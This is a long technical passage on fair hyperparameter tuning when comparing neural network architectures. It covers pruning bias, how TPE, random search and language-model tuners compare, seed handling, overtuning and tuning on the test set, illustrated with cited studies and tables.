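Many searches save compute by stopping weak trials early, which is called pruning. A common rule stops a trial if its validation score after any epoch (one pass through the training data) is worse than the median score of earlier trials at that epoch.

Pruning relies on the early ranking of configurations being close to the final one. Suppose an LSTM has two promising configurations:

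| | Error after 5 epochs | Error after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 20% | 15% |
| Lower learning rate | 30% | 13% |

If most trials have an error below 25% after five epochs, the pruner will stop the second LSTM configuration, and the search will report an error of 15% instead of 13%. If the best Transformer configurations also lead early on, pruning won't change the Transformer's result. The pruning rule then puts the LSTM at a two-point disadvantage in the comparison.

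Pruning disadvantages slow-learning architectures more if the experimenter runs all the architectures in a single search, with architecture as one of the hyperparameters. The pruner then compares slow learners directly with fast ones and may stop nearly every trial of an architecture that would have performed best in the end. With a separate search for each architecture, the pruner compares trials only within that architecture, so it removes slow configurations but not the whole architecture.

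Pruning also changes the data TPE uses. In Optuna, a pruned trial counts towards the ten startup trials, so the guided phase can begin before ten configurations have trained fully. When Optuna splits the trials into good and poor groups, it fills the good group with completed trials first and uses pruned ones only if there are too few. In practice nearly all pruned trials end up in the poor group, so pruning a trial by mistake also steers later trials away from similar configurations.

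Short trials cause a similar problem without any pruning. An experimenter may train each trial for a tenth of the final length and then retrain the winner in full, but the best configuration often depends on the length of training. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, searched for the best settings of a small language model at three compute budgets. These are the results for their baseline, which trained on ordinary text only:

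| Compute per run (operations) | Best depth (layers) | Best peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | 0.02 |
| 9 × 10¹⁸ | 20 | 0.015 |

A search at the smallest budget would have chosen a network too shallow for the largest budget and a learning rate twice the best one there. A full search would have taken too much compute for a much longer run of 50 billion tokens (pieces of text), so Stern and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 0.006 from the smaller runs and tested three others near it. None of the three worked better for the baseline.

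Such a shift may be larger for some architectures than for others, and short trials put those architectures at a greater disadvantage. The experimenter can check this in advance by training a few pilot configurations of each architecture to full length and recording intermediate scores. If the ranking at the proposed stopping point closely matches the final ranking for the Transformer but not for the LSTM, that stopping point is too early. The simplest remedy is to delay pruning for every architecture until the rankings match for all of them. If there is enough compute to run every trial to full length, turning pruning off avoids the problem. The report should also account for the compute saved by pruning, since 40 trials with half of them pruned are a smaller budget than 40 complete ones.

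### Evidence on which search method works best

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) analyses a 2020 public competition, the best-known test of Bayesian optimisation for tuning. Teams submitted search algorithms, and the organisers ran them on 60 hidden problems, each combining a standard machine-learning model, a dataset and an error measure. Every algorithm had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight.

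Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. The organisers also calculated how many trials random search would have needed to equal each algorithm's score:

| Method | Random trials needed to match its 128 |
|---|---|
| Winner (Huawei's HEBO) | 15,512 |
| TuRBO, the best method supplied as an example | 2,756 |
| Three packages with Gaussian processes | 978 to 2,114 |
| Hyperopt's TPE, default settings | 477 |
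| Random search | 128 |

Random search would need about 3.7 times as many trials to match TPE and about 121 times as many to match the winning team. These multiples are large relative to the differences in score because random search improves very slowly in later trials. On a scale where a single random guess averages 0 and the best known result is 100, the winner scored 93.5, TPE 82.4 and random search 75.8. The ten best teams all combined several methods. The second-place team took half of its proposals from TuRBO and half from an ordinary Gaussian-process package, and scored well above either method alone.

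The competition used small models that train quickly, and it measured only validation scores, which may not carry over to new data. The methods could also use results from 128 trials, far more than a typical architecture comparison would provide.

Watanabe later showed how much TPE depends on its own settings. He ran 1,024 combinations of them on 51 test problems, with 200 trials per search and ten repeats, and used the results to build an improved version. It beat the TPE of both Hyperopt and Optuna 4 on most problems, though Optuna's was better where hyperparameters could take only a few fixed values. HEBO still beat the improved version except on problems with 30 dimensions, where it took about 45 seconds to propose each of 200 configurations. That delay is serious if a trial takes seconds but trivial if it takes hours, as most network training does.

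Language models can now propose configurations too, and the evidence on how they compare with TPE is mixed. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine search methods on the single task of training a language model with about 50 million weights for five minutes. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time and ran three times with different seeds. The search space had 14 hyperparameters, but one kind of agent could instead edit the training code freely. A configuration that needed too much memory crashed and received a very bad score.

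One of the classical methods was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. It draws configurations from a multi-dimensional bell curve and moves and reshapes the curve towards the better ones. The scores below are validation losses, where lower is better, and the starting configuration scored about 0.991:

| Search method | Average best loss | Standard deviation over 3 runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
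|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent in the fixed space (Qwen, 27 billion weights) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

Within the fixed search space, TPE and CMA-ES clearly beat the language-model agents. The agent in the table hardly moved from its starting point and did worse than random search. Two other methods that used a language model in the fixed space ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, although they had access to the record of earlier crashes. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding such crashes mattered more than trying varied configurations.

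The rest of the ranking is less clear. TPE and the agent that edited code with Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. TPE and CMA-ES are also too close to separate with three runs each. The best result came from the hybrid, in which the language model was given the internal state of CMA-ES and could replace its proposal in 30% of the trials. The agents confined to the fixed space ran mainly on small and mid-sized models, and the main ones ran without step-by-step reasoning, so their results may not apply to stronger models.

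Stern and colleagues report the opposite result for their own tool, LLMTuna, which asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one configuration at a time from a fixed search space. They compared it with Optuna's TPE on a single task, with up to 30 trials. LLMTuna reached a validation loss of 0.9780 on its tenth trial, while TPE's best over 30 trials was 0.9808, on its 22nd.

This is much weaker evidence than the study by Ferreira and colleagues, because it includes only one search per method. The gap of 0.0028 is about one and a half times the standard deviation that Ferreira and colleagues measured between repeated TPE searches on a similar task, so luck could explain much of it. The language model's prompt also included the names of the three most important hyperparameters and a summary of the training code, neither of which TPE had.

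The two studies may not conflict. TPE ran about 317 trials per search in one and 30 in the other, and prior knowledge helps most when there are few results to learn from. With Optuna's defaults, 10 of 30 trials are random, while a language model can choose sensible values from the first trial.

That advantage is a problem in an architecture comparison. A language model has probably been trained on hundreds of papers about tuning LSTMs and Transformers, but on nothing about a design invented last month. Its suggestions would therefore favor the older architectures, even if every architecture got the same number of trials. TPE starts with only the ranges that the experimenter supplies.

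LLMTuna's stopping rule can also give two architectures quite different numbers of trials, because each search ends after five proposals in a row fail to improve the best loss by more than 0.001. An experimenter who uses a tool like this to compare architectures should turn off early stopping, write the instructions without hints about any one architecture, and publish them with the search space.

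None of these studies measures how much TPE gains over random search in 20 trials, a search size that many architecture comparisons have the compute to run. The gain is probably small, because ten of those trials are random and the others are guided by a good group of only one or two points. Random search loses little quality in searches this short, and its trials can also provide the curve of expected score against budget without further training. TPE becomes more attractive at 50 trials or more, where the good group has several members and TPE's advantage has been measured.

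## What a fixed seed controls and what it hides

A tuning run uses random numbers in several places, and a paper that reports a single seed may have fixed the randomness in only one of those places or in all of them. Fixing a seed makes a result easier to repeat, but the result may not be typical of what other seeds would give.

### Three seeds

The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. An architecture comparison needs at least three seeds:

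| Seed | What it determines | What fixing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler seed | The configurations that the search proposes | Lets someone repeat the search |
| Training seed | The starting weights, the order of the training data and the units that dropout switches off | Lets someone retrain a configuration and get the same score |
| Data-split seed | Which examples go into the training, validation and test sets | Gives every configuration the same examples |

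Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment, has more sources of randomness to seed. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) also lists seeds for the environment's randomness and for the agent's starting states.

Setting all of these from one number at the top of a script can cause two problems. If the training code resets a shared random generator at the start of every trial, and the search draws from the same generator, a random search will propose the same configuration repeatedly, which shows up as duplicates in the log. If nothing resets the generator, each trial's starting weights depend on how many random numbers the earlier trials used, so retraining trial 14 alone won't reproduce its original score. Using separate generators and recording a seed for each trial prevents both problems.

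All architectures should share one data split, and the test set should stay the same from the start of the search to the end of the comparison. If the researcher with 10,000 reviews draws a completely new split for the final runs, on average 225 of the 1,500 new test reviews will come from the old validation set, which the search used to choose the configuration.

### When the same seed gives a different search

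In Optuna, a user makes a search repeatable by passing a seed to the sampler, the part of the library that proposes configurations. Searches that stop trials early with Hyperband also need a fixed study name. According to Optuna's *FAQ*, a fixed seed is not enough when the search runs in parallel or the training is non-deterministic.

When several machines run a TPE search in parallel, the order in which trials finish depends on how busy each machine is. If trial 12 finishes before trial 11 instead of after it, the next proposal uses different data, and every later proposal can change too. Optuna therefore recommends running the trials one after another if the search has to be repeatable. With 20 trials of four hours each, a sequential search takes 80 hours, compared with 12 on eight machines.

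Training can also give different scores under the same seed. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because every addition rounds its result, the totals can differ in the last digits. Over thousands of training steps, these differences can grow until they affect the score. Deep learning frameworks usually have a deterministic mode that prevents this, but it often slows training.

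A small change in one score can redirect a Bayesian search, as in the earlier example where two close learning rates could swap ranks. Random search doesn't use the scores to choose configurations, so repeating it with the same seed tries the same ones even if the training runs vary slightly, although a different one may score best.

A new library version can also change the proposals. Because Optuna 5 changed TPE's defaults, the same seed will lead to different configurations than in earlier versions once the random phase ends. Optuna also doesn't support reloading a search from a Python pickle file saved in a different version, though a search stored in a database can move between versions.

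Hardware matters when speed affects the score or the budget. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, tuned three SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be made true, and scored them by running time. Minisat-HACK-999ED came first and Clasp second on Amazon's cloud machines, but the two swapped places on a university cluster. The swap may be partly luck, since each result came from the best of 12 searches. But when the researchers ran the cloud-tuned solvers on the cluster, Minisat-HACK-999ED did worse than the other two. If an architecture search has a time limit, a faster machine finishes more trials with the same seed.

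The seed alone is a weak record of a search. A log of every trial, with its configuration, score, seeds, library versions and hardware, lets a reader check which configuration won even if nobody can repeat the search exactly.

### The case for one training seed during the search

Most searches train each configuration once, and the researcher has to decide whether all trials should use the same training seed. The main argument for sharing a seed comes from simulation research, where the technique is called "common random numbers". If a seed is lucky for every configuration, it raises all the scores equally, and the luck cancels when they are compared.

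Suppose configurations A and B have noisy scores with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores across training seeds. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If both standard deviations equal σ, the variance of the difference between A and B simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ). Using different seeds for A and B makes ρ zero. A shared seed reduces the variance if it makes ρ positive and increases it in the unlikely case that ρ is negative.

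Take a noise level of 0.6 points, as in the earlier example of architectures A and B, and two configurations whose true quality differs by 0.5 points:

| Correlation under a shared seed | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the better configuration scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.97 | 70% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 91% |

A correlation of 0.5 is worth as much as training each configuration twice with independent seeds, and it costs nothing.

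The size of the correlation in a neural network search depends on what the configurations have in common. A shared validation set almost automatically makes the correlation positive, because a review that is hard for one configuration is usually hard for the others. A shared training seed probably adds less. Two configurations with the same layer sizes can start from identical weights, but those weights soon diverge if the learning rates differ, and the starting weights don't match at all if the number of layers differs. An LSTM and a Transformer have no matching weights, so there is little reason to expect a seed that helps one to help the other.

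A researcher can measure the correlation by training a few configurations under the same ten seeds and checking how closely their scores rise and fall together. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, but they can show whether the correlation is closer to zero or to 0.8.

### How a search adapts to its training seed

The shared seed removes only part of the luck. The score of a configuration λ under training seed r consists of three parts:

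score(λ, r) = m(λ) + s(r) + e(λ, r)

A trial's score combines the configuration's quality, an effect the seed has on every configuration equally, and an effect it has on that configuration in particular. With one fixed seed, the shared effect is the same for every trial and cancels when trials are compared. The configuration-specific effect remains, so the winner tends to be a configuration that happens to suit the seed.

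Fixing the seed also hides how much of a configuration's score comes from luck with that seed. If the researcher retrains the winner with the same seed, the score will be the same, so the result will look stable. In a Bayesian search, similar configurations may also benefit from the same seed, which can make a whole region of the search space look better than it is. With a new seed for every trial, the neighbours of a lucky configuration would probably score lower, and the search would move to other regions.

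Eggensperger and colleagues isolated this effect by tuning Saps, a randomised SAT solver, on a single formula, so that tuning and testing differed only in the random seeds. They scored each configuration by the number of steps Saps needed, and tuned with SMAC, which uses a form of Bayesian optimisation. In three versions of the experiment, SMAC scored every configuration on the same 1, 10 or 100 seeds. In the fourth, it used its standard method, which runs the best configurations on more seeds. They ran ten searches for each version and tested the resulting configurations on 1,000 new seeds.

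Searches with a single seed improved quickly and reached the best tuning scores, but the gains did not carry over to new seeds. Searches with 10 or 100 seeds were slower but generalised better. The standard method was fast and did best on the new seeds.

Neural networks can show the same problem. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the simple control task Acrobot, where lower scores are better. They compared random search with DEHB, an evolutionary method that tries many configurations in short training runs and continues only the best. These are the average scores of the winning configurations on the tuning seeds and on new seeds:

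| Training seeds per configuration | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one tuning seed, DEHB's configurations did more than four times worse on new seeds. One likely reason is that DEHB tries many more configurations than random search with the same compute, so it has more chances to find one that suits the seed. That doesn't explain why tuning on ten seeds didn't help. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring each configuration on several seeds makes the search harder.

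They also conclude that using more than three tuning seeds generally made the results worse, but the evidence for this is mixed. On a second task, Pendulum, random search averaged 159 on new seeds with three tuning seeds, 398 with five and 150 with ten. The standard deviation at five seeds was 486, larger than the average, so the jump may come from one or two winning configurations that failed on the new seeds.

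Agents tuned by random search on one seed scored 78 on that seed and 137 on new ones. An architecture comparison that reported its new method on the tuning seeds and its baseline on new seeds could show a large lead even if the two methods were identical.

#### Settings that work only sometimes

The worst cases are configurations that train well under some seeds and fail under others, for example because the learning rate is close to the point where training breaks down. Suppose a stable configuration always has an error of 13%, while an unstable one has an error of 12% under 70% of seeds and 90% under the rest, for an average of about 35%. A search with one training seed will select the unstable configuration 70% of the time. A search that averages three seeds will select it only when all three runs succeed, which happens 34% of the time.

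Longer searches make this worse. If a search contains five such risky configurations, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one beats the cautious configuration is 99.8% with one seed, 88% with three, and still 13% with ten. TimeMixer's failure on exchange rates in the forecasting study shows how much one failed run can worsen an average.

Schmidt and colleagues compared fifteen optimisers by tuning each with a single seed and retraining the best setting with ten. They acknowledged that the tuning sometimes picked a setting that did well only because of a lucky seed. They argue that single-seed tuning reflects real use, since an optimiser that needs ten seeds per trial would be impractical for most users. Less than 0.5% of the tuning runs failed.

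The argument is reasonable if the intended users will also tune with one seed, because an unstable method then gets the low score it would get in practice. But one search per method is only a single sample. In some cases an optimiser tuned with 25 trials did worse, averaged over ten seeds, than the same optimiser with its default settings. The chosen settings may have scored well in tuning because of a lucky seed, or none of the 25 random settings may have been as good as the default.

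### Equal sampler seeds and unequal luck

Giving every architecture the same sampler seed makes each search easier to repeat, but it doesn't give the architectures equal luck. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and each search space turns those numbers into different settings. The same random number may set the LSTM's dropout rate and the Transformer's number of attention heads.

A shared seed can favor one architecture even when both searches use identical ranges. Suppose both searches start with the same ten learning rates, several of them near 0.0003 but none near 0.003. If the Transformer works best at 0.0003 and the LSTM at 0.003, the shared seed has helped the Transformer. Another seed could help the LSTM instead.

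The effect is large for short searches. If two architectures each get an independent random search of 20 trials, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of the searches will include a configuration in the top 5% of its space.

The way to measure this luck is to repeat the whole search:

1. Run the full search for every architecture under several sampler seeds, with new training seeds each time.
2. Retrain the winner of each search with training seeds that no search has used, and average its scores.
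3. Compare the spread of these averages within each architecture with the gap between architectures.

If each architecture's average has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across searches, the gap between two architectures has a standard error of 0.71 points with one search each and 0.32 with five. A lead of 0.6 points would be unremarkable with one search each and fairly convincing with five. Running five searches of 20 trials for each of the two architectures takes 200 training runs, before the final retraining.

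The researcher should report the average of the repeated searches, because picking the best of five amounts to searching five times as long. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend running several independent searches to use many machines at once, then keeping the one that scores best on the tuning data. This is also fine in a comparison if every architecture gets the same number of searches and the stated budget includes them all.

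The effect of the sampler seed varies by task. Eimer and colleagues ran each search five times, with a budget of ten full training runs per search. They tuned three hyperparameters on both Acrobot and Pendulum. On Acrobot, the configurations DEHB selected had an average score of 72 on the tuning seed, with a standard deviation of 1 between searches. On Pendulum, those selected by random search averaged 401, with a standard deviation of 363. A single search would have been a fair summary of DEHB on Acrobot but nearly useless for random search on Pendulum.

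In *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared their model for generating artificial clinical trial patients with a rival, Surv-VAE. They repeated Optuna searches of up to 150 trials for both models under several seeds. Each model's scores changed with the seed, but their relative performance stayed stable. One search would have been enough to rank these two, but if their scores had been closer, the ranking could easily have changed with the seed. Schmidt and colleagues found that most of their optimisers were that close. Scores varied about as much between different optimisers as they did when a single optimiser was tuned again or rerun with new seeds.

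### Where to spend extra training runs

A researcher with 100 training runs per architecture can use them to test more configurations or more seeds. The better choice depends on how large the noise is. The table gives the true quality of the chosen configuration, in points above an average one, for the earlier example, in which configuration quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The values assume random search, normal distributions and independent noise, and the last row is an approximation.

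| Use of about 100 runs | Noise of 0.6 points | Noise of 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 configurations, one seed each | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 33 configurations, three seeds each | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 70 configurations, one seed each, then three new seeds for the best ten | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Trying more configurations is slightly better than repeating each one when noise is small compared with the differences between configurations, but repeating is better when noise is large. Re-scoring the best few works well in both cases because it uses the extra runs only on configurations that might be chosen. SMAC's standard method applies the same principle throughout the search. JumpStart found that scores usually varied more across configurations than across seeds, which suggests that many searches resemble the middle column, though the results on Pendulum look more like the right-hand one.

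#### Scoring each trial on several seeds

Researchers who use several seeds per trial also have to choose how to combine the scores, and two studies from 2026 made nearly opposite choices. *Reformulation-Contrastive Learning for Mixed Integer Programs* (Bouaneni, Le Bail et al., 2026) tuned two ways of training a network to represent optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each method got 56 TPE trials with three seeds per trial, or 168 training runs. The score, where lower is better, favours configurations that work reliably, because it adds half the standard deviation to the average across seeds, plus a penalty wherever the network did worse than an untrained one.

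Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest Transformer that can memorise a given number of facts. They ran 60 TPE trials for each of two learning-rate schedules. For each of three seeds in every trial, they found the smallest network width that worked, then scored the configuration by the smallest of the three widths. Small penalties for failed seeds and for spread only broke ties.

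The two rules can favor different configurations. In one of Basareh and colleagues' experiments, with 90 facts, one configuration needed widths of 3, 4 and 2 across the three seeds. Their rule gives it a score of 2.15, which beats a steadier configuration that needs a width of 3 on every seed. Under the average plus half the standard deviation, the first configuration scores 3.5 and the steadier one 3, so the steadier one wins.

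Scoring by the best seed is suitable for testing whether a network of a given size can memorise the facts, but it is a poor choice for comparing architectures by expected score because it favours erratic configurations that are likely to score worse on new seeds. Basareh and colleagues also reported their results on the three seeds used for tuning, so the published widths are probably slightly too small as estimates for new seeds.

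Researchers can sometimes remove the noise instead of averaging over it. Basareh and colleagues first trained on random samples of the facts, and found that a single unlucky sample could set training back badly. When they used every fact in every training step, in a fixed order, the smallest width that worked fell significantly and the good settings became stable across seeds. Training this way is practical only for small datasets.

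#### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Using different seeds for tuning and final training requires no extra training, because the protocol retrains the frozen configuration anyway. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for every method in a comparison, including the baselines, and ask researchers to publish both sets. The researcher should write down the seeds before the search begins, say seed 0 for tuning and seeds 101 to 105 for the final runs, so that nobody can swap an unlucky final seed for a better one later.

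Evaluating the chosen configuration on new seeds gives an unbiased final score but can't improve the configuration. If the search chose a setting that suited seed 0, the new seeds will produce a worse score, and that score will go into the comparison. Running extra seeds during the search, or a second round for the best few trials, reduces the chance of a bad choice.

### Choosing the best training seed

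Some teams train the same configuration under many seeds and keep the best network, which tunes the seed as a hyperparameter. Eggensperger and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of adapting to a seed. They concede that a tuned seed could be useful if every future experiment used the same seed and the tuning covered enough different problems, but they think the potential for misuse outweighs the benefit.

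Keeping the best network makes more sense when the trained network itself is the product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared architectures for probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. For each architecture, they trained probes with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of error rates.

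The chosen seed reduced test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across architectures, compared with the seed that had the median validation loss. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. Much of the luck on the validation set therefore did not carry over, perhaps in part because the test data deliberately differed from the validation data.

The choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of seed. With the median seed for each, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025 and a simple linear probe had 0.064. Kramár and colleagues note that this gap is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, and they advise putting effort into architectures first. However, the gap is only about five times the average gain, and it compares the best probe with one of the simplest. Their three leading probes had test losses of about 0.025 to 0.026,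 which differ by less than the median gain from choosing a seed. A team that tried 100 seeds for one of these probes and a single seed for another could have wrongly concluded that the first was better.

Kramár and colleagues avoided this by giving every architecture the same number of seeds and accounting for seed selection in their statistical test. They resampled the results of the 100 runs to estimate how often one architecture would beat another if each got 100 seeds and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. The leading probe with rolling averages beat the linear probes in every resample, but it effectively tied with the leading probe from an automated search, winning 51% of resamples.

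Picking the best seed doesn't help an architecture comparison that reports average scores over several new seeds, because a lucky score comes from one particular combination of seed and configuration. Rerunning a disappointing trial under another seed also selects for a lucky seed, and it is easy to do without noticing. If a team reruns only its own architecture's bad trials, that architecture gets extra trials that aren't counted in the budget. Each rerun should count as a trial. A trial that crashed for reasons unrelated to its settings, such as a power cut, should be rerun with its original seed.

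## Choosing the configuration and freezing it

After the search, the researcher picks one configuration for each architecture from its log of trials. The best validation score is not always enough to decide, because two trials may tie, another may have crashed under one seed, and the best one may lie at the edge of the search range. A researcher who settles these cases after seeing the scores can easily favour the new architecture without meaning to.

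### A selection rule written before the search

The selection rule should specify the metric, the validation data, the epoch whose score counts and how to average over seeds. It also has to cover ties, failed runs and winning configurations at the edge of the search space.

With 1,500 validation reviews, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.07 points, so exact ties are quite possible, and a lead of 0.2 points amounts to three reviews. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, broke ties in favour of the configuration closest to the centre of the search space and, if that also tied, the one with the lower number in the list. Preferring the configuration that trains faster would also work. The choice of tie-break matters less than choosing it in advance and applying it to every architecture.

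A trial that diverged has no usable score, and assigning it the worst possible score keeps it from being selected. A configuration that fails under only some seeds is harder to handle. The unstable configuration from the earlier example has an error of 12% under 70% of seeds and 90% under the rest. If the researcher averages only the successful runs, it scores 12% and beats the stable configuration, which scores 13%.

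Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, avoid this by accepting a setting only if none of its runs on five tuning seeds fails. They compare ordinary networks with a network that adds and removes its own units during training. A run fails if it produces infinite or undefined numbers, if a layer loses all its units, or if a layer outgrows its storage. In one control experiment, each of 24 settings failed on at least one tuning seed, and all 15 confirmation runs failed. Jin and Li reported the failures and drew no conclusion about that control's accuracy.

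The rule should also say what happens when a winning configuration lies at the edge of its search range. The range can be widened only before the freeze, with equal extra trials for every architecture. After that, the only honest option is to keep the configuration and disclose the problem. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, the best image classifiers clustered at the longest training allowed, 141,000 steps, and the best text models at the maximum of ten epochs. The researchers kept both limits because they were comparing two ways of selecting a configuration, and longer training would help both about equally. An architecture comparison can't rely on that argument, since longer training may help one architecture more than another.

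The same study used one learning-rate range, with a maximum of 0.0001, for eight text models, although ELECTRA-small's published recipe uses 0.0003. The researchers set the maximum below that because the larger models diverge at higher rates. ELECTRA-small ranked between third and seventh on the three text tasks, and these results don't show whether the limit lowered its rank.

### The top trial or a more stable one

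Because the best validation score is partly luck, it pays to retest a few leading trials before choosing, as the earlier comparison of ways to spend 100 training runs showed. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automatic version in three stages:

1. Train every configuration for 100 epochs with one seed.
2. Retrain the best three for 200 epochs with three seeds each, and rank them by their average.
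3. Train the winner for up to 1,000 epochs with ten seeds, and publish those results.

The second stage takes only nine extra runs. It excludes slow-learning configurations that rank outside the top three after 100 epochs, so more configurations should be retested when short runs predict long ones poorly.

New seeds do not remove the luck that comes from the validation data. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) measured this luck while choosing small sets of configurations meant to work well on new tabular datasets. It recorded how often a chosen set beat a random set of the same size. Sets chosen with a single validation split and a single reference for scoring won 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points less often than sets chosen with 16 resampled versions of both. Resampling only the validation data closed 60% to 84% of that gap.

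### Overtuning

A longer search can end with a worse configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give this a formal definition. The incumbent λ*ₜ is the configuration with the best validation score after *t* trials, and test(λ) is the true error of λ on new data. Then

overtuning after *t* trials = test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), over all s ≤ t

This is how much worse the current incumbent is than the best incumbent so far. Relative overtuning divides it by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration:

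relative overtuning = overtuning / [test(λ*₁) − min test(λ*ₛ)]

Suppose a search has three incumbents, with these invented errors:

| Incumbent found at | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Trial 7 | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| Trial 31 | 14.1% | 15.3% |

The overtuning is 15.3 − 14.9 = 0.4 points. The largest improvement was 16.5 − 14.9 = 1.6 points, so the relative overtuning is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25, meaning the search lost a quarter of that improvement. If the true error of trial 31 were 16.9%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the researcher would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

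A validation score can be optimistic without overtuning. At trial 7 the validation error was already 0.4 points too low, but the search had not overtuned, because it had still picked its best incumbent.

#### How often it happens

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning from the published logs of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of the searches showed none, and 70% had a value below 0.1. Overtuning was severe in about 10%. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

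These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent improved the test score by more than 0.001 over the first configuration, because dividing by such a small improvement gives meaningless values. Some of those searches may have ended with a worse score than they began with, and others with about the same score, so the share of severe cases among all searches could be higher or lower than 10%.

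#### What makes it more or less likely

To find what causes overtuning, they analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, covering four learning algorithms and ten binary classification problems. The table gives their estimates as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that a search shows any overtuning divided by the chance that it shows none.

| Change | Odds of overtuning are multiplied by |
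|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times | 0.62 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| A neural network instead of a linear model | 3.3 |
| CatBoost, a tree method, instead of a linear model | 5.0 |

Five-fold cross-validation trains each configuration five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time, and averages the scores. The average is more reliable than the score from a single split, but each trial takes five times as much compute. For networks that train for hours, a researcher can use cross-validation only for the leading trials.

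The last two rows matter for architecture comparisons because one architecture can lose more to overtuning than another, even with the same budget and validation data. In two of the seven studies, neural networks overtuned more than boosted trees did. The final test score should include this loss because it comes from the tuning procedure, but a reader may wrongly blame the architecture for a loss that more validation data would have prevented.

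Longer searches overtuned more often, although the effect levelled off. Two Bayesian methods overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did. One of them, HEBO, also chose configurations that did better on new data.

Other remedies helped less. Stopping a Bayesian search early reduced the amount of overtuning only modestly. Drawing a new validation split for every trial made overtuning slightly more common overall, though it helped when each trial used a single split and the score was ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples. Schneider and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Lévesque on 118 datasets, in which setting aside extra data for the final choice made results worse because it left less data for the search. Choosing the configuration with the best predicted score rather than the best observed score could improve results.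 This works with a Gaussian process but not with TPE, which doesn't predict scores.

### Tuning on the test set

Choosing the configuration by its test score biases the final result, but it happens regularly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* lists well-known code bases that do it, often because the official test labels are secret. The standard PyTorch example for ImageNet scores the network on the public validation set after every epoch, keeps the best version, and reports its score on the same images. The reported scores for BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used text models, come from the same public data used to choose their settings.

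The researchers measured how much this matters on five datasets, with eight architectures on each. MNIST-1D consists of small synthetic signals and CIFAR-10 of photographs. The other three test whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For every architecture they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

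1. Draw a new split into training, validation and test data.
2. Train 30 random configurations.
3. Pick the one with the best validation accuracy, and separately the one with the best test accuracy.
4. Compare the test accuracy of the two.

This took 36,000 trained models and about 8,000 GPU-hours. The second column below gives the range, across the eight architectures, of the average gain from choosing on the test set. The other columns count how many architectures moved up in the ranking.

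| Dataset | Gain in test accuracy (points) | Moved up when only that model used the test set | Moved up when all models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
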